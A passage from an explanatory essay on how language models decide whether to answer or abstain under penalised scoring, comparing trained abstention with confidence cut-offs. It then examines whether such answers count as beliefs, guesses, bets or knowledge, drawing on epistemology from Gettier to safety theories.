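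3. A right answer gains reward if its confidence is above the cut-off and loses reward if it is below. A wrong answer does the opposite, and the amount grows with the distance from the cut-off.

Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.7. It gains reward if a strict limit puts the cut-off at 0.8, because the system would have withheld it, but loses reward if a looser limit puts the cut-off at 0.6. CARE also rewards the model for using a wide range of confidence values, and keeps the rewards for correct answers and for a low Brier score.

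When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, coverage at a 5% limit averaged 42.4% over three mathematics test sets, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. Both methods had 73.1% accuracy when answering every question. After training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, coverage on other subjects was 23.6%, against 12.3% for RLCR.

These coverage figures are optimistic because Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the correct answers to the test questions to choose the ideal cut-off for each system. A designer would have to estimate the cut-off from other questions. The gains were also less consistent for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. After training on mathematics, its coverage at 5% risk on the mathematics tests was only 0.7%. After training on HotpotQA, its coverage on other subjects was 5.0%, compared with 7.8% for RLCR.

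When Rodriguez and Rohrbach calculated the cut-offs from 5,000 or 10,000 answers that included replies from earlier versions of the model, coverage at the 5% limit fell to 0 on mathematics. They think the old replies no longer represented what the current model could answer correctly, a problem that R-Tuning's fixed labels share.

A CARE confidence also can't be treated as a probability. If the cut-offs stay fixed, the expected value of the part of the reward based on them is (2p − 1) times a quantity that rises with the stated confidence, so it is highest at a confidence of 1 whenever p is above 0.5. The Brier part favours the true probability, but removing it made little difference to the results. A confidence of 0.9 may therefore rank an answer correctly without meaning that it has a 90% chance of being right, so a program should not compare it directly with t.

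### A trained decision or a cut-off?

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialised copies with an RLCR model on the same MATH problems. A program returned the RLCR model's answer only if the model stated a confidence of at least L/(1 + L). The last column gives the copies' advantage in points per hundred problems.

| Penalty L | RLCR: correct | RLCR: wrong | Specialised copy: correct | Specialised copy: wrong | Copy's advantage |
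|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

Some of this advantage comes from how the program used the RLCR confidences. At a penalty of 2, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.67 withheld another 8% of answers. About 80% of these were right, so the program should have given them. Keeping the cut-off at 0.5 would have reduced the specialised copy's advantage from 4.4 points to about 1.2. At a penalty of 10, a cut-off of 0.83 would have reduced it from 18.6 points to about 12. Recalibration would have helped RLCR, though the specialised copy would probably still have won at the highest penalty.

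A trained decision may also help on reasoning problems because the model can decline before it has a complete answer to assess. In a sample of 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that 59% mentioned time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The training prompt included an instruction to decline if the model could not finish within about 4,000 tokens. These abstentions seem to reflect a decision to stop searching as well as doubt about a particular answer.

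In a comparison by Terven and colleagues, a cut-off did better than training the model to decide for itself whether to answer. They trained Qwen3-14B to do this in four versions of the training, with three runs of each. They also tested two programs that left the answering model unchanged. One used the model's P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions. The other used a learned selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The table gives scores in points per question, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. It shows the most successful of the four training versions, which used all three training thresholds and matched the reward to the stated threshold.

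| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: selective risk | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained decision | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always decline | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt did, but both programs scored higher on TriviaQA. The selector gained because its signal was better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to readjust P(True), its score didn't improve.

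The selector's coverage also changed much more with the threshold. On 200 TriviaQA questions, it fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.60 to 1% at 0.95, and the selector's score stayed above 0 throughout. Coverage for the trained decision shown in the table fell only from 30% to 25%, and its score was below 0 at thresholds of 0.75 and higher.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. Mohamadi and colleagues trained for one penalty at a time, on thousands of problems that a program could check. Terven and colleagues used 504 questions for reinforcement learning and tested thresholds that weren't used in training. Their twelve reinforcement-learning runs took about 24 hours, while the three selector runs took less than two hours. In Moon's training experiments, the trained decision and the cut-off scored almost the same on Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't resolve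 the disagreement.

Training a model to decide when to decline looks better when the penalty is known in advance, the answers are easy to check and there is enough data to train a separate copy. A cut-off on a learned confidence signal works better when the penalty changes or the budget is small, and conformal methods can give it a statistical guarantee. Unlike a cut-off, which can only withhold answers, reinforcement learning can also improve them. TruthRL raised the share of correct answers on CRAG from 49% to 57%, even though the model declined more often.

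Both approaches can fail on new kinds of questions. On Natural Questions, the four methods in the last table that answered any questions all scored below 0. TruthRL, trained on CRAG, scored −0.9 points per hundred questions at a penalty of 1 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. That was much better than the untrained model's −60.5, but slightly worse than declining every question, which would have scored 0. Mohamadi and colleagues had better results with transfer between similar subjects. On a second medical exam with much longer questions, their medical model with a penalty of 5 got 86% of its answers right, above its threshold of 83%, but it answered only 6% of the questions.

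Grading errors may make transfer look worse than it is. Terven and colleagues marked an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed reference answer. They reviewed 150 replies and found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score on Natural Questions from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes 0. These errors can also distort training, because a model that loses points for correct answers learns to decline questions it could have answered.

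## Is an answer given for points a belief, a guess or a bet?

Training and cut-offs can both lead a system to answer when the expected score is positive. A gambler who takes good odds does much the same, without having to believe that the horse will win. This suggests an argument that an answer given for points is only a bet:

1. A system that follows the threshold rule answers because the expected score is above 0.
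2. Raising the penalty can turn the same answer into an abstention, although the evidence hasn't changed.
3. Beliefs don't change with payoffs.
4. So the answer is not a belief.

"Belief" here means outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives "I think I switched off the gas" as an example of how people report such a belief, and contrasts it with credence. A system that follows the rule needs at least something like a credence, because it compares a probability with t. The dispute is over whether the system also believes its answer.

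### Testing the premises

The first premise describes an ideal system. The small models in Moon's tests reacted to the presence of a scoring rule but barely to the number in it, so expected score doesn't explain their answers. The argument therefore doesn't apply to them, though this doesn't show that their answers are beliefs.

The second premise holds only for some answers. If an answer's chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.9, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes it no longer worth giving. An answer with a 0.95 chance of being right is worth giving at both penalties.

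The third premise sounds like common sense. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, says that he can't make himself believe in a god on the basis of a wager, however much he might want to. But payoffs might remove a belief even if they can't create one. According to the book chapter *Rationality*, a rational person stops taking something for granted when the consequences of being wrong would be too serious, and regards it only as highly probable. Someone might believe that an elevator holds ten people until they have to load it. The chapter adds that people can't consciously reason about whether to drop a belief for this reason, because doing so already calls it into doubt. By that standard, a system that works out whether 0.8 is above the threshold no longer takes its answer for granted.

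Answering is an act and belief is a state. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that one can occur without the other. A football fan may believe that her team will win but decline a bet on it at poor odds. If she accepts a bet at good odds, she is betting on something she believes. An answer can likewise be both a bet and an expression of belief.

### Belief as a bet on the truth

A more ambitious reply accepts the comparison with betting and extends it to belief itself. Carl Hempel in 1962 and Isaac Levi in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) asked what a person should believe if true beliefs have value and false ones have a cost. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who gains R for every true belief and loses W for every false one. Having no belief on a matter is worth 0. By the same algebra as for exam points, believing a claim with probability P has a positive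 expected value when

P > W/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = L, this is the exam threshold, L/(1 + L). Dorst reaches the same formula in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* and calls believing something "an epistemic bet". He arrives at a version of the Lockean thesis, the view that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. Both philosophers draw on William James, who held that people have two separate aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and must weigh them against each other.

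Easwaran starts from the value of a true belief, R, and the penalty for a false one, W, rather than from credences. Suppose that exactly one of three horses, A, B and C, will win a race. Whichever horse wins, two of the claims "A will lose", "B will lose" and "C will lose" are true and one is false. Believing all three is therefore worth 2R − W, and believing none is worth 0. If W is less than 2R, believing all three is better, even though the believer knows that one of the beliefs is false.

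One set of beliefs can dominate another, just as guessing dominates abstaining under plain accuracy scoring. Easwaran argues that a rational person's beliefs are never dominated. He proves that beliefs are not dominated if they match the threshold rule for some probability function that gives every situation a chance above 0. He treats the probabilities as only a mathematical tool for summarising the beliefs, so a person doesn't need credences as well. Dorst takes the opposite view, that credences are the real states and a belief is just a high enough credence.

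On either account, the third premise is false if "payoffs" includes the value of truth and the value of avoiding error. Someone who begins to care more about avoiding error has a higher threshold for belief, and should drop some beliefs even without new evidence.

Dorst also thinks that the threshold depends on the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to say "I think Steve will", although he will probably lose. Dorst starts with a gain of 1 for a true belief and a penalty of 2 for a false one. The threshold is then 2/3, so nobody qualifies. But the question asks for a name, which makes naming the wrong person less serious. Once the penalty falls to 0.923, the threshold is just below 0.48 and Steve qualifies. If a single rival held the other 520 tickets, the answer would be the rival,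 and the penalty wouldn't need to fall as far.

### How points differ from the value of truth

The two kinds of value differ even though they share a formula. A measure of accuracy must rank a true belief above no belief, and no belief above a false one. An examiner can ignore this order. Zong and colleagues offered GPT-5 mini 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer. This would be absurd as a measure of accuracy, because having no opinion would be far better than having a true one.

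Small penalties cause a different problem. If a true belief gained more than a false one lost, a person about to toss a fair coin could believe both "heads" and "tails" and be sure of a net gain. Easwaran therefore assumes that W is at least as large as R, and Dorst assumes that W is larger than R. Exams can use penalties below 1 because candidates can usually give only one answer to each question. Dorst's variable thresholds can fall below 0.5, as in Steve's case, but the threshold for the opposite claim must then rise enough to prevent belief in both.

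The examiner also sets the exam threshold, while the threshold for belief depends on what the person values or is trying to find out. Suppose someone's threshold for belief is 2/3, and she faces the five questions from the first section, with chances of being right of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. She believes her answers to the first two. At a penalty of 3, she should give only those two. At a penalty of 1, she should also give the third, which she doesn't believe. At a penalty of 9, she should leave the second blank, although she believes her answer. With no penalty, she should answer all five.

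Dorst could reply that the scoring rule changes what the test taker cares about. On his account, being told "I just want your best guess" makes error matter less and so lowers the threshold for belief, and a rubric with a small penalty might have the same effect. That is plausible for some test takers. But a student who faces a penalty of 9 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday need not care more about the truth on Monday, since she may just want a good mark on both days.

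### The lottery paradox

Threshold accounts of belief face a problem that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.9. The chance that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so a person should believe that it will lose. The same applies to every other ticket. If she may also believe whatever follows from her beliefs taken together, she should believe that all 100 tickets will lose, even though she is certain that one will win.

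Three principles conflict here: a high enough probability justifies belief, a rational person believes what follows from her beliefs, and a rational person's beliefs are consistent. The main responses differ over which principle to change.

Easwaran and Dorst allow someone to believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. This makes sense if beliefs are like exam answers. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and a test has a question for each ticket on whether it will lose. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Answering "yes" every time gets 99 questions right and one wrong, for a guaranteed score of 99 − 9 = 90. If another question is whether all the tickets will lose, the best answer is "no", which is inconsistent with the other 100 answers taken together.

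Easwaran applies the same reasoning to an author who believes every claim in her book and also believes, because earlier books have had errors, that it contains an error. The difficulty comes from combining the claims. If a language model's reply contains 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%.

Other philosophers deny that a high probability is enough for belief. Some require more than statistical evidence. Others say that belief aims at knowledge, and most epistemologists deny that the holder of a lottery ticket knows before the draw that it will lose. Dorst replies that these philosophers are describing a different state, being sure. Certainty doesn't lead to the paradox, because if two claims each have a probability of 1, so does the claim that both are true. But if belief requires certainty, hardly any answer given under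 a finite penalty expresses a belief.

A third response makes belief depend on the question. In Levi's theory, as Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, summarise it, the expected value of an answer is

P − kq/n,

where P is its probability, n is the number of possible outcomes, k is the number of outcomes that the answer leaves open, and q is a number from 0 to 1 that measures boldness. The best answer includes every outcome with a probability above q/n and rules out those below it. If the question is which of 100 tickets will win, each has a probability of 1/100, which is never below q/100, so the person rules out none of them. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two outcomes. With q = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25, and she believes that the ticket will lose.

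Holguín's answer to the paradox is similar. In his example, James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. A person can reasonably say "I think London" when asked which city Bond is in, and "I think Germany" when asked which country. Holguín holds that each answer is rational for its own question, and that beliefs have to fit together only within one question. However, hardly anyone would give those two answers in a row, and a listener might conclude that the speaker thinks London is in Germany. Holguín accepts that, on his view, people are mostly unaware that what they think depends on the question.

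### Is an answer a guess?

Many answers given for points express beliefs if ordinary belief is weaker than most philosophers suppose. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that people can believe something with relatively little confidence, while asserting it requires nearly complete confidence. Everyday speech gives this view some support. "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds normal, while "It will probably rain, but I don't think it will" sounds contradictory. By this standard, an answer given at a penalty of 1, where the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5, would usually express a belief, though not one that justifies a flat assertion.

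*Strong belief is ordinary* replies that English has other ordinary words for belief besides "think" and "believe", and that several of them fail the linguistic tests for weakness on which Hawthorne and colleagues rely. English may have words for both a weak and a strong state. If so, whether a model's answer is a belief depends on which state we mean.

Holguín holds that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. On this view, a rational guess never leaves out an outcome that is at least as likely as one it includes. Suppose four horses in a race have chances of winning of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. A person may rationally name the favourite, the top two or the top three, or say that she has no idea, but she may not name the first and third while leaving out the second.

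This account conflicts with Dorst's. Suppose one expert gives horses A, B and C chances of winning of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. The first can reasonably think that A will win, but the second can't, despite being more confident in A. No single confidence threshold for "A will win" gives both results. The rule for penalised tests avoids the problem because a system first picks its most probable answer, then compares that answer's probability with the threshold t.

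Holguín's account has nothing like the second step. It sets no minimum probability for the favourite, and two people with the same credences can differ over whether to name it or stay neutral. Holguín concludes that what a person thinks is partly a choice. Under a scoring rule, two people with the same credences who want the highest expected score must make the same decision, unless the probability equals the threshold.

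Dorst and Mandelkern explain why people choose different guesses. They propose that a guesser balances the probability that a guess is true against how much it rules out. If a guess has probability P and rules out a share Q of the possible outcomes, its expected value is

P × J^Q,

where J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values a specific answer. Their example is a student, Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Judging by earlier students' choices, there is a 38% chance that he will go to Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. The table gives the value of the sensible guesses for three values of J.

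| Guess | P | Q | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As J rises, the best guess becomes more specific and less likely to be true. The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2025) reports an experiment on how people guess the colour of a ball from a box. When the box held nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, most people named one colour. When it held 6, 3, 2 and 1 of the four colours, about half named one colour and half named two. The theory fitted these results fairly well.

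A false guess is worth 0 in this model, however specific it is, so nothing corresponds to the penalty L. The guesser can choose how much to say, but most tests for language models don't offer that choice. A language model that replied "in autumn" to the question about Kalai's birthday would be right, but the question asks for a day and month.

The theory also allows "I don't know" to be read as either the least specific guess, equivalent to "one of the four", or a refusal to guess. Both score 0 points on a penalised test.

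The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday show how the accounts can differ. Suppose the model regarded all 365 dates as equally likely. Holguín would not count "3 July" as a rational thing to think, because it leaves out 364 dates that are just as likely. Dorst and Mandelkern allow guesses between equally likely outcomes, such as calling heads before a fair toss, so on their account "3 July" would be an acceptable guess.

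Ernest Sosa distinguishes guessing from judging by what the person is trying to do. Both involve trying to give a true answer, but someone who judges also tries to get it right through competence rather than luck, which Sosa calls answering aptly. An unsure quiz-show contestant who names an answer because it could win a prize is guessing, since the contestant wants the answer to be true but doesn't claim to be a reliable source on the matter.

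Sosa's other example is an eye exam. As the letters get smaller, the patient becomes unsure but keeps reading them out because the examiner asks for more. Good eyesight may be making every one of these answers correct, but the patient doesn't know this and is, from their own point of view, guessing. A model could be in a similar position if it is reliable on a subject but its confidence signal is too low. A rule that forces it to answer would produce correct replies that it would otherwise withhold. But without a usable estimate of its own reliability, the model could hardly be making judgements in Sosa's sense.

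### Does a model have credences to bet with?

A bet in the full sense requires a credence that explains why the person takes it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti, defined credence in terms of betting. As Easwaran describes the account, someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim if she would pay any price below 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and would sell one for any price above 0.7.

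In one of the equivalent forms of penalised scoring, a correct answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, where t is the stated threshold. Answering is then the same as paying t for a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is correct. Raising the threshold raises the ticket's price, so the highest threshold at which a model still answers a question would be its credence in the answer.

Moon's small models didn't always act as if they had a fixed credence. They sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is like refusing a ticket at 50 pence and then buying it for 90. Wang and colleagues' models hardly responded to the threshold, and Kumaran and colleagues' larger models followed it only loosely.

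These failures don't prove that the models lack credences. A buyer may have a steady opinion about a betting ticket and still misunderstand its price. Most of the models Moon tested hardly used the threshold even when the prompt told them the probability that their answer was right, so the failure lies partly in comparing that probability with the threshold. The betting account of credence is also disputed. Easwaran notes that people don't always have such neat dispositions to bet. Some philosophers therefore treat a credence as a commitment to regard certain bets as fair, or as the best overall summary of a person's decisions. Others think that credences guide action but must be different in kind from dispositions to act.

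Researchers could instead try to measure a credence directly. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, the figures scientists report may be generally false, because the methods may not accurately measure the models' actual credences.

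Measures of a model's confidence can disagree, which makes this worry more serious. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence and measured their confidence by token probability, repeated sampling and the models' own stated confidence. When the evidence supported the right answer with only a guess or a vague memory, the first two measures rose slightly, but stated confidence didn't change significantly. When the evidence contradicted the correct answer, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. If all three measured one credence, they should have moved in the same direction.

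Irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged, but it lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71. Its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the extra text seems to have disrupted its answers as well as its confidence in them. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer ones also give conflicting signals. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, the model's own rating and its recalibrated answer probability each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other, so neither could be the single credence behind the decision.

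Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, it should tend to be right, fit with the model's other representations, work in the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. The evidence so far is uneven:

- **Accuracy:** Several signals do much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.
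- **Coherence:** The conflicting signals and the reversals count against it, although a faulty comparison with the threshold could explain some reversals.
- **Uniformity:** Orgad and colleagues' probes and Kadavath and colleagues' classifier did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task.
- **Use:** Steering Gemma's activations changed how often it abstained, but the steering may not have acted on an estimate of correctness.

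No single signal in these studies clearly meets all four conditions. People don't meet them perfectly either. For example, they guess more when a test presents the same outcomes as losses, but few would conclude from this that people have no degrees of belief. Dorst suggests describing imperfect thinkers with a set of credences instead of one exact number. If a model's credence in an answer covered the whole range from 0.4 to 0.95, declining at a threshold of 0.5 and answering at 0.9 would both fit it. But a range that wide allows almost any decision, so it does little to explain the one the model made.

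The answers are easier to describe as bets when a program outside the model applies the threshold. The program uses one number for each answer and never buys a ticket at a higher price after refusing it at a lower one. Under the betting definition, the model and program together would have a stable credence in each answer. That stability wouldn't be enough for belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because the program could bet just as consistently using a signal unrelated to whether the answers were right.

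## When does a correct answer count as knowledge?

A bet on a true claim pays out however the bettor came to choose it. Knowledge takes more than that. Nearly all philosophers agree that being right by luck isn't enough, but they disagree about what counts as luck. Five imaginary cases bring out the differences:

- **Capital:** A model says that the capital of France is Paris, which it has met in many thousands of texts.
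- **Birthday:** A model that has never read Adam Kalai's birthday picks a date at random and happens to be right.
- **Treaty:** A model gives the correct year for a minor treaty. Its confidence is 0.8, and 80% of its answers with that confidence are right.
- **Chemist:** A model says that the chemist Anna Keller was born in Basel. It has read nothing about her and has confused her with a violinist of the same name. By coincidence, both women were born there.
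- **River:** A model says "I don't know" when asked which river runs through a small town. When made to answer, it names the right river every time.

We assume that the models' answers express beliefs, unless an account provides its own reason to deny this. The table shows what each account implies.

| Account | Capital | Birthday | Treaty | Chemist | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Yes | Only if a guess is a belief | Yes | Yes | Only if the model believes it |
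| Justified true belief | Yes | No | If 0.8 is reason enough | Yes | Only if the model believes it |
| Reliabilism | Yes | No | If 80% is reliable enough | Depends on the set of questions | Only if the model believes it |
| Safety | Yes | No | Depends on where the errors come from | No | Only if the model believes it |
| Aptness | Yes | No | Yes, if the success is due to skill | No | No, since it made no attempt |
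| Knowledge first | Yes | No | Open | No | Open |

### True belief and Gettier's objection

In 1992, Crispin Sartwell defended the simplest account of knowledge, that it is just true belief. The correctly guessed birthday seems to refute this. Sartwell replies, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues explain in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), that a guess isn't a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. But this doesn't help with the chemist, because the model's belief about Basel is true and fits everything else it has wrongly attached to her. Plato raised a similar worry in the *Theaetetus*, where a skilful speaker persuades jurors of something true that only an eyewitness could know.

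The traditional remedy is to require justification, meaning a good reason for the belief, which rules out the birthday case. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still be right by luck. In a well-known example from Roderick Chisholm, a man sees what appears to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. The chemist case has the same structure, because the model has a respectable source for its answer but the source is about someone else.

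Arithmetic can go wrong in the same way. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, including how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August itself. If nobody had arrived that day, the same mistake would have given the correct figure.

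One response to Gettier is to add that the reasoning must not depend on a false step. This excludes the sheep, the chemist and the lucky version of Gemini's subtraction, but not an example Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry drives through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. His reasoning doesn't depend on a false step, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. A model would be in Henry's position if it had learned the dates of a hundred saints from a book in which ninety-nine were invented, and someone asked it about the remaining one.

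It is also unclear what would justify a model's answer. Fierro and colleagues list several candidates, including text in the training data, a correct chain of reasoning and the probability given by a calibrated model. The model may be 95% confident about the chemist, because it has a detailed memory of the violinist, and only 80% confident about the treaty. If probability justifies an answer, the answer about the chemist would be better justified, although it is the less plausible case of knowledge.

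### Reliable over which questions?

Reliabilism, which Goldman developed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't defend it. This suits language models, because researchers can measure how often a model is right, while the reasons it gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Picking dates at random is rarely right, so the birthday answer isn't justified. Goldman left the required success rate vague, so the theory doesn't settle whether 80% is enough to justify the treaty answer.

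A worse difficulty is that the treaty answer has more than one success rate. Suppose the model correctly answers 92% of history questions, 80% of the questions it answers with this confidence, 55% of questions about minor treaties, and this exact question every time. The answer belongs to all four sets, so each figure is a correct success rate for it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, known as the generality problem, in 1998. They argued that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the set, and that without one the theory can't be applied to any particular belief.

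Engineers face the same choice when they pick questions for calibration. Moon's calibration curve for well-known subjects lost points on obscure ones. An engineer can sensibly set a cut-off based on which questions users will send, but it would be odd if a model stopped knowing the year of a treaty because its users' interests had changed.

Some reliabilists reply that the psychological process that produced the belief determines the right set. Researchers might eventually be able to identify this process in a model. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had recognised Andrej Karpathy's name without recalling one of his papers. Recognising a name and recalling a fact could therefore count as separate processes with their own success rates. But a researcher can describe either process in more or less detail, and the rate may change with the description.

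In the chemist example, whether the model knows depends on how the process is described. If the process is "answering from text that contains the person's name", it is right most of the time, so the model knows. If it is "answering from text about a different person with the same name", it is hardly ever right, so the model does not know. Reliabilists naturally prefer the narrower description here, but the theory itself gives them no reason to.

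Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. His character Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour argued that this belief is irrational from Norman's own point of view, so it can't be knowledge. A model resembles Norman if it is reliable on a subject but its confidence signal doesn't reflect this. Many reliabilists accept that such a model would know, and argue that people are reluctant to say so because they are reluctant to trust it.

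### Would it have been wrong next time?

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have all defended versions of this condition. Safety differs from reliability in that it concerns what could easily have happened with a single belief, rather than how a long series of beliefs turns out. Philosophers mostly have to imagine these alternatives when the believer is a person, but researchers can produce some of them for a language model by asking it again.

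Full Fact's team did this with 22 questions. The models often gave accurate answers, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some answers changed from day to day. TRT Haber reports that several models, asked when England last won a major football trophy, correctly answered 2025, the year of the women's European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. A model that answers 2025 one day and 2022 the next had, at best, a true belief on the first day that could easily have been false. However, asking again on another day does not repeat the test exactly, because a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages and its developer may have updated it.

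In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark's 544 prompts came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, and all five scored 100% when one success in four was enough. They averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated attempts and versions. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two kinds of score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

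A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get four out of four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A correct answer from such a model may come from a question it always gets right or from one it often gets wrong, and a single attempt can't show which.

The figures probably overstate how unstable answers to ordinary questions are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results reflect perception more than recall of facts. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also describes models as having made significant progress on the test in six months.

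A model calibrated at 0.8 can make its 20% of errors in two ways, and whether its correct answer about the treaty is safe depends on which. The model may give the correct year in eight attempts out of ten and some other year in the remaining two. Its answer is then unsafe, because it could easily have given a wrong year. Alternatively, it may always give the same year for this treaty, but consistently give a wrong answer to a fifth of the other questions it answers with equal confidence. Repeating the question then doesn't show whether the answer is safe. It is safe if the model learned the year from many independent histories and unsafe if it learned it from one careless web page.

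The definition must be amended to handle claims that couldn't have been false. Suppose a model guesses that 17 × 24 is 408. The product is 408 in every possible situation, so this lucky guess counts as safe. A lucky guess at someone's birthday raises nearly the same problem, because the date was fixed long ago. Defenders of safety therefore also consider what else the same method could easily have produced, including false answers to similar questions. Picking a date at random would usually have produced a false answer, so the birthday guess is unsafe.

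Similar questions matter even when a model's answers never change. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research. In 2025, using GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, but it recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported ones. A system that always said "supported" would be right about every supported hypothesis each time it was asked, so repetition alone would make those answers look safe even though the system couldn't tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

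How far to vary the circumstances is a matter of judgement. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report, researchers from University College London and UNESCO tested models on climate science in English and 12 other languages. For nearly half of the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages. If a change of language is a nearby possibility, many of the correct English answers were unsafe. In another part of the study, users argued with 15 models, whose accuracy fell by 30–35%. Usually the first objection was enough, even if it was only "I don't think that's right". This drop is weaker evidence against safety, because a model can form a belief in a safe way and then be talked out of it.

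Philosophers have also argued that safety is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge. Pritchard himself gives an example that shows it isn't sufficient. A man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that moves at random, while a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs could hardly be false, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because the room is following the thermometer. A model would be in the same position if a novelist rewrote her characters' birthdays to match its guesses.

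Juan Comesaña argues that someone can know something even if they could easily have been wrong about it. In his example, Judy gives a guest correct directions to a Halloween party. The host doesn't want Michael to find the party and would have moved it if Judy had reported seeing him. The guest very nearly came dressed as Michael. If he had, Judy would have given him the same directions and reported seeing Michael, and the directions would have been wrong. Comesaña thinks that the guest still knows where the party is. Those who disagree can say that the guest was lucky to learn it from Judy at all.

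### Sosa's huntress

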